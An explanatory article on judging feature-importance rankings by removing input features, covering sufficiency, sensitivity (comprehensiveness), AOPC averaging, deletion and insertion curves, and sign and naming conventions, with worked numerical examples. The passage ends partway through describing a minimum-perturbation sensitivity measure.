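# Sufficiency and sensitivity: judging feature-importance rankings by removing features

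## Why are feature rankings tested by removing features?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Sorting these numbers ranks the parts from most to least important. People use such rankings to debug and audit models, and to decide whether to rely on a prediction in fields like medicine and lending. Different methods often produce different rankings for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to tell good rankings from bad ones. The usual tests remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. The two most common scores are sufficiency, which measures whether the prediction holds when only the top-ranked parts are kept, and sensitivity, which measures how far the prediction falls when those parts are removed. Most papers call the second score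 comprehensiveness.

### One sentence, two rankings

"Great movie for a great nap!" is a joke at the movie's expense. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, gave the sentence to a publicly available sentiment classifier, a model that sorts texts into negative, neutral and positive. It returned a probability of 0.92 for positive, 0.06 for neutral and 0.01 for negative. To find out why, they ran several attribution methods on it, two of which gave these values:

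| Word | SHAP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| great | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.05 |

SHAP ranks the two "great"s highest and "nap" lowest, which would mean that the word "great" produced the prediction and the punchline had no effect. The gradient method ranks "nap" first. Someone trying to fix the model would draw opposite conclusions from the two columns.

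A feature is a part of an input that a tester can remove separately, such as a word in this example, or an image patch or table column in others. An explainer is a method that gives each feature an importance value, and the ranking is the order of the features by that value for one prediction. The predicted-class probability is the probability that the model assigns to the class it chooses, which is 0.92 here.

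The conflict is common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explainers. 22 almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought the raw values from different explainers could not be compared, so they looked at the order of the features, usually the top five to ten. In a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described either using an arbitrary habit to resolve the conflict, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve it.

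### What the explainers compute

Papers on these tests often use the same five explainers. The gradient explainer measures how much the model's score for a class would change if a feature changed by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) computed this for every pixel of an image in a single backward pass through the network. For text, the tiny change applies to the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model.

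Plain gradients can miss important features. A model's output can rise as a feature grows and then level off, and where the output is level the gradient is zero, even if that feature caused the entire rise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients to address this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method moves in a straight line from a blank baseline, such as a black image, to the real input and adds up the gradients along that line.

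Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, measures importance without gradients. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one word at a time, left the rest in place and took the change in the model's output as that word's importance. Some words had negative importance. For example, one negative review called the movie flat but a performance in it "revelatory", and the model judged the review more accurately without that word.

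LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many copies of the input with random features missing and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these predictions, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and uses each feature's weight in the linear model as its importance.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee describe the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It adds features one at a time, records how far each one moves the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order of adding them. Exact values are hard to compute, so in practice SHAP approximates them.

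All five are defensible readings of the word "important", and two of them can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers start at 0, and the first rises to 1 while the second rises to 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, since it alone limits the result, whereas the Shapley calculation splits the credit equally. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. A recent survey, Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), extends the point to the whole field, since every such method rests on choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. So we can't decide from the definitions alone which ranking of the nap sentence to believe.

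### Why people cannot mark the answers

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that judging rankings by asking people which makes more sense confuses plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

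They also show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. An explainer could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with it than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers or the wrong ones.

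A faithful explanation can also look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the message headers. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A human grader who expected theological words at the top of the ranking would have rejected the explanation, even though it correctly revealed a flaw in the model.

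In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how far a model can depart from human reasoning. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each item has a document, a question and several candidate answers. The model answered 65.7% of the items correctly. They then replaced every question with an empty string and ran the same model again. It gave the same answer as before on 64.0% of the items: 68.4% of those it had originally answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had got wrong. In most of the unchanged cases, the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer fell by less than 0.1.

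People need to see a reading-comprehension question to answer it reliably, so any human annotator would mark words in the question as important. But for many of this model's predictions, the faithful ranking could well put those words near the bottom. Ju and colleagues do not dismiss human annotations entirely. Most explainers are never given any, so when a ranking matches them, the match probably came from the model. However, a mismatch does not show that the explainer is wrong, so human annotations cannot serve as an answer key. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explainer should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and that human labels describe what the model should have done.

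### What takes the place of an answer key

If human judgement can't be the standard, the natural alternative is to compare a ranking with the model's own reasoning, but that reasoning is hard to get in a usable form. A researcher who has the model can rerun every multiplication in it, but that does not yield a list of words in order of importance, which is what the explainer was supposed to produce. For this reason Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call the checking of explanations fundamentally ill-posed, because people want explanations when they lack the true reasoning, and without it they cannot grade the explanations. So an odd ranking always has two possible causes. When the gradient method puts "nap" first, either the classifier really did depend on "nap" in some strange way or the explainer got it wrong, and no one can tell which from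 the ranking alone.

Researchers can, however, change the input and run the model again. Zhou and Shah identify one principle behind the tests in common use, which is that changing an important feature should have a large effect on the prediction. An experiment can therefore check a ranking. If the ranking is right, removing the top-ranked words should sharply lower the predicted-class probability, and keeping only those words should leave it roughly unchanged. The test doesn't depend on human opinion about which words ought to matter, and it works equally well on correct and incorrect predictions.

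Removing features gives a provisional answer for the nap sentence. Attanasio and colleagues removed growing shares of each explainer's top words and averaged the results. The probability of "positive" fell by 0.41 for SHAP's ranking and by 0.34 for the gradient ranking. When they kept the top words and dropped the others, it fell by 0.09 for SHAP and 0.21 for the gradient. SHAP did better on both measures. LIME, which also put "nap" first, did far worse, with a fall of only 0.01 when its top words were removed. Attanasio and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to treat "great" as a sign of praise whatever the context. The experiment covers only one sentence and one model, and the gap between SHAP and the gradient on the first measure is modest, but it at least gives a reason other than taste to prefer SHAP's column of the table.

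### From image patches to a benchmark

The removal test for rankings was developed in computer vision. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) looked for an objective way to compare heat maps, which colour each pixel of an image by its importance. They divided images into squares of nine by nine pixels and overwrote the squares with random values, starting with the one the heat map rated most relevant. After each step they recorded the model's score for the class, which should drop quickly if the heat map is good. They overwrote 100 squares per image, nearly 16% of its area, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and compared three explainers with a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, performed best on all three datasets. Gradient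 heat maps did poorly, and on one dataset did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues also stated that a heat map shows what the classifier treats as relevant, which need not match human intuition or even fall on the object in the picture.

Sufficiency comes from a separate line of work on text models that explain their own predictions. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together. The first picks out a few words of the input, called a rationale, and the second predicts from those words alone. Training rewards rationales that are short but sufficient for an accurate prediction, without using labels for which words to choose. For a beer review that gives five stars for appearance, the rationale should be a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

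A rationale can be sufficient without explaining the prediction, as Yu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. The two networks can learn a code in which the first selects a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The second can then predict perfectly from a single punctuation mark, even though all the useful words have been left out. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network that tries to make the prediction from the leftover words, and trained the first network to make the third one fail. They named the new requirement comprehensiveness. On a scathing beer review, a version without the third network selected little more than "looks" and the word "no" twice, while the full system selected "cloudy", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", among other words.

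In Lei's and Yu's work, these were conditions imposed on a model during training. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned them into scores for judging explanations of a trained model. The benchmark collects seven English-language datasets, including movie reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Its faithfulness scores combine the two conditions from Yu and colleagues with Samek and colleagues' idea of removing features in order of rank and averaging over several cut-offs.

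When DeYoung and colleagues measured both plausibility and faithfulness, the two often favored different methods. They compared LIME with attention weights, which are numbers inside many language models that set how much each word counts when the model combines them. People often read these weights as explanations. Attention agreed better than LIME with the human markings on five of the seven datasets. LIME had higher comprehensiveness scores on all seven, although both methods scored close to zero on the clinical-trial reports. DeYoung and colleagues offered their scores as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. Within a few years, Zhou and Shah described comprehensiveness and sufficiency as by far the most widely used metrics of their kind.

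## How are sufficiency and sensitivity computed?

Computing either score requires a ranking of one input's features and a model to query. For a single cut-off, the tester runs the model three times and subtracts the outputs to get the scores. Papers use different cut-offs, averaging methods and sign conventions, so scores published under the same name are often not comparable.

### From a ranking to two numbers

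The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the model on the full input and note the class it predicts. All later steps track the probability of this class, even if the model switches to another one when features are missing.
2. Sort the features by the explainer's values, highest first.
3. Choose k, the number of top features to test.
4. Make two altered inputs. In the first, keep the top k features and ablate the others, which means deleting them or putting a replacement value in their place. In the second, ablate the top k and keep the others.
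5. Run the model on both altered inputs.
6. Subtract each result from the probability for the full input.
7. Repeat for other values of k and for other inputs, and average.

If f(x) is the probability of the predicted class on the full input x, the two scores are:

Suff_k = f(x) − f(top k kept)

Sens_k = f(x) − f(top k removed)

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give both formulas under these names in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Both scores measure a drop in probability, so the name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a ranking whose top features suffice has a low sufficiency. By convention, a high sensitivity counts in the ranking's favor, though Sridhar and colleagues also interpret a low one as a sign of a robust model.

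Sensitivity uses the probability of the class the model originally predicted, even if removing features changes the prediction. Suppose that deleting both "great"s from the nap sentence lowered the probability of positive from 0.92 to 0.30 and raised that of negative to 0.60. The sensitivity would be 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62, even though the model would now predict negative.

A made-up model with four features shows the arithmetic. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the probability of the predicted class is

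f = 0.10 + 0.40A + 0.20B + 0.15C + 0.05D

With all four present f is 0.90, and with none it is 0.10. One explainer ranks the features ABCD, which is their true order of influence, and another ranks them DCBA. For ABCD at k = 1, keeping only A gives 0.50, so the sufficiency is 0.40. Removing A leaves B, C and D, which also give 0.50, so the sensitivity is 0.40 too. The other cut-offs work in the same way:

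| k | ABCD: Suff | ABCD: Sens | DCBA: Suff | DCBA: Sens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

ABCD does better on both scores at every cut-off from 1 to 3. At 0 and 4 the tester keeps or removes all the features, so the ranking makes no difference.

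Every feature in this table supports the class, so no score is negative, but negative scores are common with real models. A negative sensitivity means the model was more confident without its supposedly important features, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive. A negative sufficiency, which is less strange, means the model was more confident with only the top features than with the whole input. LIME's average sufficiency was −0.154 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Gains and losses cancel in an average, so a mean near zero can hide large changes on individual inputs.

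### Choosing k, or averaging over it

A cut-off splits the features into two groups, and the score ignores the order within each group. The rankings ABCD and BADC have the same score at k = 2, and ABCD and ADCB have the same score at k = 1. The score at a single k therefore reflects little of a ranking's order.

DeYoung and colleagues started with one k per dataset, equal to the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that people had marked as evidence. This takes little computation and makes the explainer's selection about as long as a human's. Zaman and Belinkov see two problems with it in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022). Without human markings there is no obvious k to choose, and if k varies by dataset, scores from different datasets are not comparable.

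To get around this, DeYoung and colleagues also average over several cut-offs. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, add up the five falls in probability, and divide by six, because they also count a zeroth step that removes nothing. That step adds no fall, so it only shrinks the average. A ranking that cut the probability by 0.90 at all five cut-offs would have an average sensitivity of 0.75. They define the sufficiency average analogously. Taken literally, its zeroth step keeps no tokens, which adds the same constant to every ranking's total.

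Using percentages does not make long and short texts fully comparable. The clinical-trial reports in ERASER average 4,761 tokens, so the top 1% is about 48 tokens. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, another ERASER dataset, average 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% are both less than one token and the score depends on how the code rounds.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use four levels and no zeroth step. They keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens for sufficiency, and remove the same shares for comprehensiveness.

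For a text of L words, Zhou and Shah remove one word at a time until none remains, and average over all L + 1 steps, including the one with nothing removed. This average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. The formula comes from Samek and colleagues, who stopped after 100 squares of each image because they were interested mainly in the most relevant regions. They also averaged over all images in a dataset and repeated the random overwriting ten times, producing 1,000 altered images for each picture and ranking. DeYoung and colleagues call their average over five bins AOPC as well, so readers can't tell from the name alone which steps went into a score.

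The four-feature model shows how much the scheme matters. Suppose that a tester rounds every share up to a whole feature, so that 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% all mean one feature and 50% means two:

| Average over | ABCD: Suff | ABCD: Sens | DCBA: Suff | DCBA: Sens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER's bins, with zeroth step | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Levels of Hase and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
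| Every step from 0 to 4 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

ABCD does better than the other ranking under all three schemes, but its sensitivity for the same model ranges from 0.37 to 0.51 depending on the scheme. Averaging over every step separates the two rankings least, because the first and last of the five steps are the same for every ranking. In a long text, those two steps would barely affect the average.

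The two measures also differ in how much of the input they leave in place. ERASER's bins and the levels of Hase and colleagues both stop at half the input, so sufficiency is always computed with at least half the input removed, and sensitivity with at least half intact. On ERASER's movie reviews, a random ranking had an average sensitivity of 0.058 and an average sufficiency of 0.330. Removing up to half the words at random had little effect on that model's output, while keeping only a few random words had a much larger one.

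Averaging over every step removes this imbalance. Removing the top k features of a ranking leaves the same input as keeping the top L − k features of the reversed ranking. So for any model, the average sensitivity of a ranking equals the average sufficiency of its reverse, which is why 0.29 and 0.51 swap places in the last row of the table. When rankings are drawn at random, each is as likely to be drawn as its reverse, so expected sensitivity and sufficiency must be equal. Zhou and Shah's random baseline on a sentiment classifier fits this closely, with a sensitivity of 0.218 and a sufficiency of 0.212.

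Under any scheme, a raw score means little without a random ranking to compare it with. Of the three explainers that DeYoung and colleagues tested on e-SNLI, LIME had the best sufficiency, at 0.389, while a random ranking scored 0.487. On the movie reviews, 0.389 would have been worse than random.

### When the two scores carry the same information

In both tables, the sufficiency and sensitivity of a ranking add up to 0.80 in every row. This holds for any additive model, that is, any model whose output is a constant c plus a fixed contribution from each feature that is present. Let T be the total contribution of the top k features and R the total contribution of the rest. Then:

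f(x) = c + T + R

f(top k kept) = c + T

f(top k removed) = c + R

Subtracting the second and third lines from the first gives Suff_k = R and Sens_k = T. Their sum is

Suff_k + Sens_k = T + R = f(x) − f(nothing kept)

For the four-feature model, the sum is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. It depends on neither the ranking nor k, so either score can be calculated from the other. Reporting both scores for an additive model therefore adds no information, and a ranking that does better on sufficiency must also do better on sensitivity. Zhou and Shah combine the scores by subtracting sufficiency from sensitivity, but in an additive model the result is twice the sensitivity minus a constant, so it adds no information either. The derivation assumes that the tester ablates features in the same way for both scores.

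Few classifiers are additive in this sense, since a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each feature and then squeezes the total into that range, so the same feature moves the probability a lot near 0.5 and very little near 1. The two scores therefore no longer add up to a constant. But at any given k, both are still better for the ranking whose top k features have the larger total weight, so they always put two rankings in the same order. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) prove that sorting the features of such models by Shapley value gives the best possible order for the whole sequence of removals.

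The scores can disagree about two rankings only if features interact less uniformly, so that what one feature adds depends on which others are present. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four on/off features in which the scores disagree, even though adding a feature never lowers the output. Scaled to a probability, the output is 1.00 for the full input and 0 for the empty one. One explanation ranks features 2 and 3 highest and has a sufficiency of 0.65 and a sensitivity of 0.75. Another ranks features 3 and 4 highest and has a sufficiency of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.95. The first is better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and the second is better on sensitivity, where higher is better. In an additive model, each explanation's two scores would add up to 1.00, but here they add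 up to 1.40 and 1.65.

### Only the order counts

The second step of the procedure keeps only the order of the numbers an explainer produces. An explainer that gives A, B, C and D the values 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 describes the four-feature model perfectly. One that gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 greatly understates how far A stands above the rest, but it gets exactly the same sufficiency and sensitivity scores. Zhou and Shah prove that, in general, both scores depend only on the order. An input with L features therefore allows at most L! different results, one for each possible order, which is 24 for four features.

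Other measures do use the values. Explanation infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues compare with the two removal scores, is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from an explainer's values and the change that actually occurs. If the tester removes one feature at a time from the four-feature model, the first explainer above has an infidelity of 0 and the second about 6.3. An explanation with an infidelity of 0 can still have poor removal scores. In the model that Shanklin and colleagues constructed, a third explanation has an infidelity of 0 because its values match the effect of removing each feature singly, but its sufficiency of 0.95 and sensitivity of 0.70 are both the worst of the three.

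The sorting step also requires choosing between signed values and absolute sizes. Suppose the four-feature model had a fifth feature that lowered the probability by 0.30. Sorting by signed value puts it last, which is correct if the ranking is meant to show what supports the prediction. Sorting by absolute size puts it second, and removing it then raises the probability and lowers the sensitivity. Not every explainer provides signed values. The gradient explainer in Zhou and Shah's comparison gives only the length of each word's gradient, which is never negative, so it can't show whether a word raises or lowers the predicted probability.

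### Curves and decision flips

Image researchers usually report areas under curves. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed, most important first, and measures the area under this deletion curve. A good ranking makes the probability drop early, so a smaller area is better. The insertion curve starts from a canvas without the image's detail and adds the pixels back in the same order. For this curve, a larger area is better.

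These areas are close to the averages over every step. ABCD's deletion curve passes through 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, so its average height is 0.39, which is f(x) minus ABCD's average sensitivity of 0.51. The insertion curve has an average height of 0.61, which is f(x) minus ABCD's average sufficiency of 0.29. But nobody subtracts the areas from f(x), so a model that was less sure of the original image tends to have a smaller deletion area whatever the ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues also remove pixels by setting them to a constant colour but insert them into a blurred copy of the image. The two curves therefore don't run between the same endpoints, and the additive identity would not hold even in an additive model.

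Hama and colleagues adapted the curves to regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as a house price and its output has no natural zero. They draw a straight line from the output for the full input to the output with every feature replaced, and measure the area between this line and the curve. For the four-feature model, the line passes through 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. ABCD's deletion curve is 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15 below the line at the three middle steps, and DCBA's is 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20 above it. In an additive model, the area for a random order is zero on average, so the sign of the area shows whether a ranking does better than the average random order.

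For tabular data, Shanklin and colleagues list two related measures, PGI and PGU, which randomly perturb the values of features instead of removing the features. PGI perturbs the top-ranked features, which should change the prediction a lot, and PGU perturbs the others, which should hardly change it. PGU uses the absolute size of the change, so a rise in the model's output counts against the ranking as much as a fall.

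Decision-flip scores depend only on changes in the predicted class, not on changes in its probability. Zhou and Shah describe two. The first is whether removing the top-ranked word changes the class. The second is the fraction of words removed, in order of rank, when the class first changes, or 1 if it never does. Suppose the four-feature model keeps its prediction as long as the probability is at least 0.50. Removing A leaves exactly 0.50 and removing D leaves 0.85, so neither removal flips the decision and the first score is the same for both rankings. The second score differs, because ABCD flips the decision after two of the four features and DCBA only after all four. Flips are easier to explain to a user than a change in probability, but they discard a lot of information, such as the difference between the two rankings' sensitivities at k = 1, which were 0.40 and 0.05.

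### Signs and names

Some papers report how much of the prediction remains instead of how much is lost. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the difference so that higher sufficiency is better, and bounds the result between 0 and 1. If a paper reports one minus the loss, ABCD's sufficiency at k = 1 becomes 0.60 instead of 0.40, and DCBA's becomes 0.25 instead of 0.75. A reader who misses the reversal will pick the wrong ranking. The bounded score also doesn't show when the top words alone make the model more confident than the full text did.

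The sign can change within a single paper. Hase and colleagues define sufficiency as a loss, where lower is better, but then say their search aims to find the explanation with the highest sufficiency, or the lowest comprehensiveness. Taken literally, this would select the worst explanations. It makes sense if the score there means the probability that remains after ablation, and elsewhere they do describe the best explanation as the one that keeps the model's confidence highest.

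Papers sometimes swap the two names. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) describes sufficiency as the change in probability after removing the top-ranked token, and comprehensiveness as the change after removing the context around it. This is backwards, although the equations below the description are the standard ones. The paper applied the scores to models trained on random strings of punctuation with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. All the scores were within 0.07 of zero, so readers can't tell from them which version the paper computed. The description also uses the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted class. These are the same when the model is right, but when it is wrong, the score is for a class the model did not choose.

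"Sensitivity" has other meanings. Samek and colleagues use "sensitivity analysis" for gradient heat maps, which are explanations rather than tests of explanations. Minimum-perturbation sensitivity is the smallest change to the top features that flips the prediction. A small value of this measure means that the features matter a great deal, which is the opposite of what a small Sens_k means.

You can identify an unfamiliar formula by checking its value when k covers every feature. Sufficiency, defined as a loss, must then be 0, and sensitivity must equal f(x) − f(nothing kept). If sufficiency is 1 instead, it measures what the model retains rather than what it loses. If the two results are swapped, the names have been swapped too.

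## Is a high sensitivity score good or bad?

It depends on whether the tester is grading a ranking or a model, since both affect how far the probability falls without the top k features. A large fall is good for a ranking, because it means the explainer found features that the prediction depended on, but bad for a model that is meant to hold up when it loses a few features. Researchers interpret the score both ways, sometimes in the same paper.

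### Two readings of one formula

DeYoung and colleagues take a high value to mean that the removed words influenced the prediction. Hase and colleagues also treat higher values as better, reasoning that a good explanation identifies more of the evidence behind the model's confidence.

Sridhar and colleagues use the same formula, but in their main results they treat a lower score as an improvement. They study missingness bias, a systematic shift of predictions towards certain classes when features are ablated, and propose correcting it by adjusting a trained model's outputs. They tested the correction on an image classifier that sorts brain MRI scans into three kinds of tumour or none, ranking features with LIME and SHAP and replacing the removed features with black patches. The correction lowered sensitivity. They conclude that the corrected model is more robust and does not depend too heavily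 on its top features, and that robustness can help a model generalize and reduce the risk of adversarial behavior. In their appendix, they write that a higher score indicates that the features "were critical to the prediction", while a lower one suggests a more robust model.

Either a high or a low sensitivity score can be good, depending on the purpose. Low sensitivity is better for a hospital that wants its classifier to spot a tumour even when part of the scan is missing. But a radiologist who wants to know which part of the scan led to the diagnosis should want an explainer whose top-ranked patches have high sensitivity.

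But low sensitivity alone does not make a model good. A classifier that gave every scan a 0.90 probability of "no tumor" would have a sensitivity of 0 for every ranking at every k, and it would be useless. Reading low sensitivity as robustness therefore makes sense only alongside a check of accuracy. Sridhar and colleagues did this check and found that the corrected model was about as accurate as the original or better at every level of ablation.

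### The same score from a wrong ranking and a correct one

A sensitivity score can't be interpreted alone. In the four-feature model from the previous section, where A, B, C and D are worth 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, the backwards ranking DCBA has a sensitivity of only 0.05 at k = 1.

Another model has 16 features worth 0.05 each and the same base of 0.10. Its output for the full input is 0.90, as in the small model. All its features matter equally, so every ranking is correct, and removing whichever feature comes first lowers the output by 0.05. A sensitivity of 0.05 can therefore come from either the worst possible ranking or a correct one.

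Removing a fixed percentage of the features instead of a fixed number doesn't solve the problem. A quarter of the features is one feature in the small model and four in the large one. Removing four features from the large model lowers the output by 0.20, but a ranking of the small model that wrongly puts B first also scores 0.20.

What does separate the cases is knowing how other rankings of the same model would score:

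| Model and ranking | Sensitivity at k = 1 | Average random ranking | Best possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four features, DCBA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Four features, ABCD | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sixteen features, any ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

DCBA does much worse than a random ranking of the same model's features, while a ranking for the 16-feature model matches both the random average and the best possible score.

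If the tester compares two rankings on one fixed model and input, with the same method of ablation, f(x) cancels out. Any difference in sensitivity comes from which features are at the top of each ranking, and higher is better. To compare scores across models, the tester also needs the scores of a random ranking and the best possible ranking. Scoring a random ranking takes only a few extra runs of the model, but finding the best one takes many. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found the best ranking for short restaurant and business reviews by trying every order of removal. The best average score was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be near the top for the first and poor for the second. *Normalized AOPC* recommends rescaling scores before comparing models.

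### A sturdier model or a worse ranking?

Sridhar and colleagues reran LIME and SHAP on the corrected MRI model, so both the model and the rankings could have changed between the two measurements. The lower sensitivity could mean that the model became more robust, the rankings became worse, or both.

Suppose a correction halved the weight of every feature in the four-feature model and raised the base to 0.50. The output for the full input would still be 0.90, and ABCD would still be the right order, but its sensitivity at k = 1 would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. The score would also fall to 0.20 if the model stayed the same and the explainer switched to putting B first. Comparing each score with the average for a random ranking distinguishes the two cases. That average is 0.20 on the original model, so a score of 0.20 there is no better than chance. On the corrected model the average is 0.10,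 and 0.20 is the best possible score.

A fall in sufficiency doesn't show that the rankings are more accurate either. Sridhar and colleagues found that sufficiency also fell, and they interpret this as a sign of more accurate rankings. But in the example, ABCD's sufficiency at k = 1 falls from 0.40 to 0.20 without any change in the ranking. Even the backwards ranking DCBA gets 0.375 on the corrected model, which is better than the correct ranking's 0.40 on the original. If both scores of an additive model fall at the same k, their sum also falls, and changing the ranking can't alter that sum.

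The way Sridhar and colleagues trained the correction also makes lower scores likely. They trained it on scans with about half the patches blacked out at random, to predict the class that the original model had chosen for the complete scan. The better it learns this, the less the prediction should change when patches are missing, whether or not an explainer ranked them highly. The correction also applies to complete scans, so it can change f(x). If it lowers f(x), the model has less probability to lose when patches are removed.

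Sensitivity therefore most likely fell because the corrected model is less affected by black patches. The drop is weak evidence about the rankings, which may also have become better or worse. One could check by scoring the old rankings on the corrected model, the new rankings on the original model, and random rankings on both. Sridhar and colleagues plot sensitivity only for the MRI scans and do not describe a comparison with a random ranking.

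Hase and colleagues ran into a similar situation with text, and we can use their numbers for a rough version of this check. They trained some classifiers on ordinary inputs together with copies that had most of the words removed, then tested the models by removing words at random. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, these classifiers were up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on the reduced texts than ordinary models, which Hase and colleagues count as an improvement. They tested explanations with comprehensiveness and count lower scores as worse, but the scores were often lower for the specially trained models. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, they searched directly for high-scoring sets of words, and the highest average they reached was 72.78 points for ordinary models and 47.80 for the specially trained ones.

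The best score found by the search estimates the best attainable score. LIME's score on BoolQ also fell, from 52.02 for the ordinary models to 36.25 for the new ones, but it rose from 71% to 76% of the best score found. So there is little sign that LIME had become worse at ranking words. The new models lost less confidence when any explainer's top words were removed. Hase and colleagues warn that it would be a mistake to prefer the ordinary models because they seem "more easily explained".

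Robustness to random removal also doesn't require low sensitivity to the top features. On SNLI, the best comprehensiveness found was 87.95 for ordinary models and 86.18 for the specially trained ones. The specially trained models were much more robust to random removal, but they still lost nearly all their confidence when the most important words were removed. Random removal is therefore the cleaner test of a model, because a low score can't result from an explainer missing the important features.

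### The smallest change that flips the prediction

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, object to removing features at all. Replacing features with a reference value changes some much more than others. If the reference is black, bright pixels change a lot and dark ones hardly at all, so an explanation that scores well may leave out a dark-colored dog. They propose instead changing the features slightly, in whichever direction most damages the prediction.

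Their measures rest on the assumptions that a small change to the important features should be enough to flip the prediction, and that changes to the other features should have a weaker effect as long as the important ones stay fixed. Both measures give the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction. The first allows changes only to the top features, so a low value is good. The second allows changes only to the remaining features, so a high value is good. The first corresponds roughly to sensitivity and the second to sufficiency, but with both directions reversed.

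Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, adapted the first measure to several language tasks and called it simply "sensitivity". This is the minimum-perturbation sensitivity mentioned in the previous section. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the test changes these numbers instead of the words. If e(x) is the table of embeddings for the input, y is the predicted class and r_k is the set of top k tokens, the measure is:

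ε(r_k) = min ‖δ‖, subject to class(e(x) + δ) ≠ y

Here δ is the change to the embeddings, and it must be zero for every token outside r_k. Its size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Finding the exact minimum is intractable for a large network. Yin and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent, a standard way of attacking a model:

1. Choose a radius, which limits how far the embeddings may move in total.
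2. Calculate the gradient of the predicted class's score, and move the embeddings of the top tokens a step in the direction that lowers the score.
3. If they have moved beyond the radius, bring them back to its edge.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, up to 100 times.
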